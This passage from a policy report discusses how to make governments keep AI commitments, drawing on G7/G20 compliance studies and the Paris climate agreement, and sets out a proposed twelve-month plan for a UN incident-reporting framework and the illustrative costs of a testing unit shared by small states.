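Naming someone to act has no consistent effect on compliance either. Bracht and Nguyen linked it to slightly higher compliance in the G7 (*Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts*, 2018) but lower compliance in the G20 (*Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*, 2018). The G7's climate promises with deadlines have scored 76% for compliance, close to the average for all subjects (Pirzada, *G7 France*).

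The five-part test is therefore a way to check whether governments have kept a promise, but it may do little to make them keep it. It is still useful, because an organiser who learns in June that a task is late can act before November.

Kirton and Rapson also found that promises mentioning developing countries scored almost 10% lower than those that didn't, which should worry governments without frontier AI. If the same holds for AI, the offers that persuade poorer countries to sign most need a deadline, a funder and an outside reviewer.

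### Pledge-and-review in the Paris climate agreement

The 2015 Paris climate agreement applies pledge-and-review to almost the whole world. Each country sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. Governments report on their progress every two years, technical experts review the reports, and all the members review their collective progress every five years. A committee can help a country that has fallen behind but can't punish it.

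Forecast warming has fallen since governments adopted the agreement. At the time, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to the UN Environment Programme. In 2025 it put the figure at 2.8°C under existing policies, and at 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met their targets in full. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the fall, and the agreement's own effect is uncertain because nobody can observe the same decade without it.

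Adherence to the Paris Agreement has been poor. Only 13 of its 195 parties submitted their new climate targets by the February 2025 deadline, and 64 had done so by the end of September. The United States has left the agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2016, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of players to pledge money towards a shared goal. Letting players review one another's pledges led them to promise more, but had little effect on how much they paid. Governments have voters and reputations to think about, so review may influence them more than it did the players.

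In a later, more encouraging survey, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Dannenberg asked more than 800 climate diplomats and scientists in 2022 which countries would keep their pledges. The experts thought the countries with the boldest pledges, mainly in Europe, were also the most likely to meet them, and credited this largely to stable government institutions. Review probably helps governments that already intend to act and have the staff to do so.

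Copying the Paris method for AI would be difficult because it is harder to check from outside whether AI promises are kept. Researchers can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics and satellites without its cooperation, but they can't see what a developer tested before a release or whether a bank kept quiet about an incident. Without access to test records, a review of AI promises could only check whether governments and companies had sent in their paperwork.

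### A twelve-month plan for the Bridgetown request

The framework that Guterres requested at Bridgetown covers too much for governments to negotiate as a treaty in one year. The plan below aims instead for a non-binding text whose one firm duty is to report serious AI incidents on a common form. The plan also includes a standard format for test results and money for small states to do their own testing. The text would list independent oversight of frontier models only as a subject for further talks, since that oversight depends on the American and Chinese governments.

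The plan is a proposal, and nobody named in it has agreed to these tasks.

| When | Task | Who | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Put one official in charge and write a handover note | Guterres | Name published by 31 December |
| January 2027 | Confirm the November date or change it | New secretary-general | Letter to all UN members |
| January | Form a core group of eight to twelve governments | Barbados, Norway and Finland | List with one official for each |
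| February | Choose a national contact for incidents | National ministers | Public directory |
| By 31 March | Circulate the first draft and the form | Core group | Draft on a UN website |
| April | Try the form on past incidents | A dozen governments and five developers | 30 completed forms |
| May | Get a definition of a serious incident into the New York text | Dialogue co-chairs | Agreed wording |
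| June | Pledge money at the Geneva summit | Donor governments and companies | Sums with payment dates |
| July and August | Revise the draft and list the laws it affects | Core group and justice ministries | Second draft and list |
| September | Announce who will sign | Heads of government at the General Assembly | Public list |
| October | Settle open points by a two-thirds vote | Governments that have endorsed the aim | One official text |
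| By 23 November | Open the text for signature | Barbados and the UN | Signatures, each with a date for a first report |

The first risk is the change of UN secretary-general in January. The UN's digital office will remain after the change, so the official in charge should come from that office rather than from Guterres's personal staff. If no letter has arrived by the end of January, the core group can continue with Barbados as the only host and ask the UN just for a room and translation.

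Companies can help most by testing the form in the April trial. Several of the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are already public, so developers can report those on the form without revealing anything new. The form should also draw on existing law, because companies will object less if they can copy their answers from a form they already have to send. California has public reporting rules for frontier developers, and it has coordinated with New York on what counts as an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

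In May, the co-chairs will need support from governments that dislike new UN rules. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders unanimously agreed at Évian to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. When the core group proposes the format for test results, it can cite this agreement to the American delegation. If the New York text leaves out the definition, the group should keep its own definition and continue, though it will have less claim to speak for all 193 UN members.

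Whoever leads for each country should send the finance ministry a request for 2028 funding by June, even though the plan's text won't be final. Many governments settle the next year's budget in the autumn, so a finance ministry that first hears of the plan at the signing in November will have set nothing aside for it.

### What a shared testing unit would cost

Guterres said the Bridgetown summit could help every country test whether AI systems work safely in its own conditions, according to allAfrica. Most small states can't afford their own testing institute, but ten of them could share one. The figures below are illustrative annual costs in US dollars, based on assumed salaries and prices.

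| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Eight testers at $120,000 | $960,000 |
| Four staff for incidents, law and administration at $70,000 | $280,000 |
| Native speakers and local experts, $40,000 for each state | $400,000 |
| 16 rented H100 chips at $3 an hour | $420,000 |
| Fees for using companies' models | $200,000 |
| Office, security, travel and training | $350,000 |
| Reserve of 15% | $390,000 |
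| Total | $3,000,000 |

This works out at $300,000 a year for each state. If donors paid half for the first three years, they would spend $4.5 million in total and each state would pay $150,000 a year.

The budgets of existing institutes suggest that $3 million a year is low but not absurd for a unit shared by ten states. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The American institute received $10 million for 2024. Britain's has about £66 million a year, nearly thirty times the cost of the shared unit. With $3 million, the ten states could check how a model behaves in their own languages, repeat some of the developer's tests and run a shared incident desk, but they could not study whether the model helps people to make pathogens.

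The salary figure is the weakest assumption, because good testers can earn far more at an AI company. Paying the eight testers $250,000 each would raise the total to about $4.2 million. The unit could save money by borrowing specialists from larger institutes for a few months at a time, but it would then depend on those institutes' priorities.

The unit also needs to pass the five-part test. A regional secretariat could be responsible for it and open it by January 2028, and the founding agreement could specify each state's contribution. Its yearly target might be to test the five most widely used models in every member's main language. An institute from another region could repeat one test in ten and publish any differences. Developers would also need a deadline for responding to the unit's findings.

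### Signs that a plan is failing

The earliest sign of trouble, and the easiest to find, is a task that nobody is responsible for. The organiser can telephone each government and ask who is responsible for its part. If two ministries each name the other, nobody is doing the work. The head of government's office can usually settle this in a day, but someone has to ask it to. A shared task that no government will take on should be publicly removed from the plan, because leaving it in makes the rest look less serious.

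Every negotiation misses some deadlines, and one miss with a good explanation is not a crisis. A second miss on the same task usually means that the task is too big or that somebody powerful dislikes it. Reducing the task often works better than extending the deadline. For example, if twelve governments can't agree on a full form by March, they may be able to agree on its first five questions. The organiser should also publish the names of late governments on the day of the deadline, since an average across all governments wouldn't show which ones are late.

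If a donor announces money without a payment date, it probably won't arrive soon. The organiser can ask for a schedule of transfers and list the item as unfunded until the first transfer arrives. With half the money, a testing unit planned for ten states could start with five and add the others later, which is better than opening for all ten and dismissing staff after a year.

A failure to pass laws takes the longest to detect, because parliaments are slow even when a government is keen. At the signing, the organiser can ask each government which law or regulation it will change and when the proposal will reach parliament. Small countries may need a model law to adapt. Some may need no new law, if their bank regulator or cybersecurity agency can already require incident reports. If a government has proposed nothing after 18 months, the organiser should list it separately from those that have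 acted, and members could suspend its vote on changes to the form. They should still accept its incident reports, which are useful even if its parliament passes nothing.

If every government and company reports full success in the first year, that is also a bad sign, because either the measures are too easy or people are afraid to admit problems. A reviewer can pick a few reports at random and ask for the records behind them. Requiring each signatory to describe one thing that went wrong may also help, because it would make admitting failure routine.
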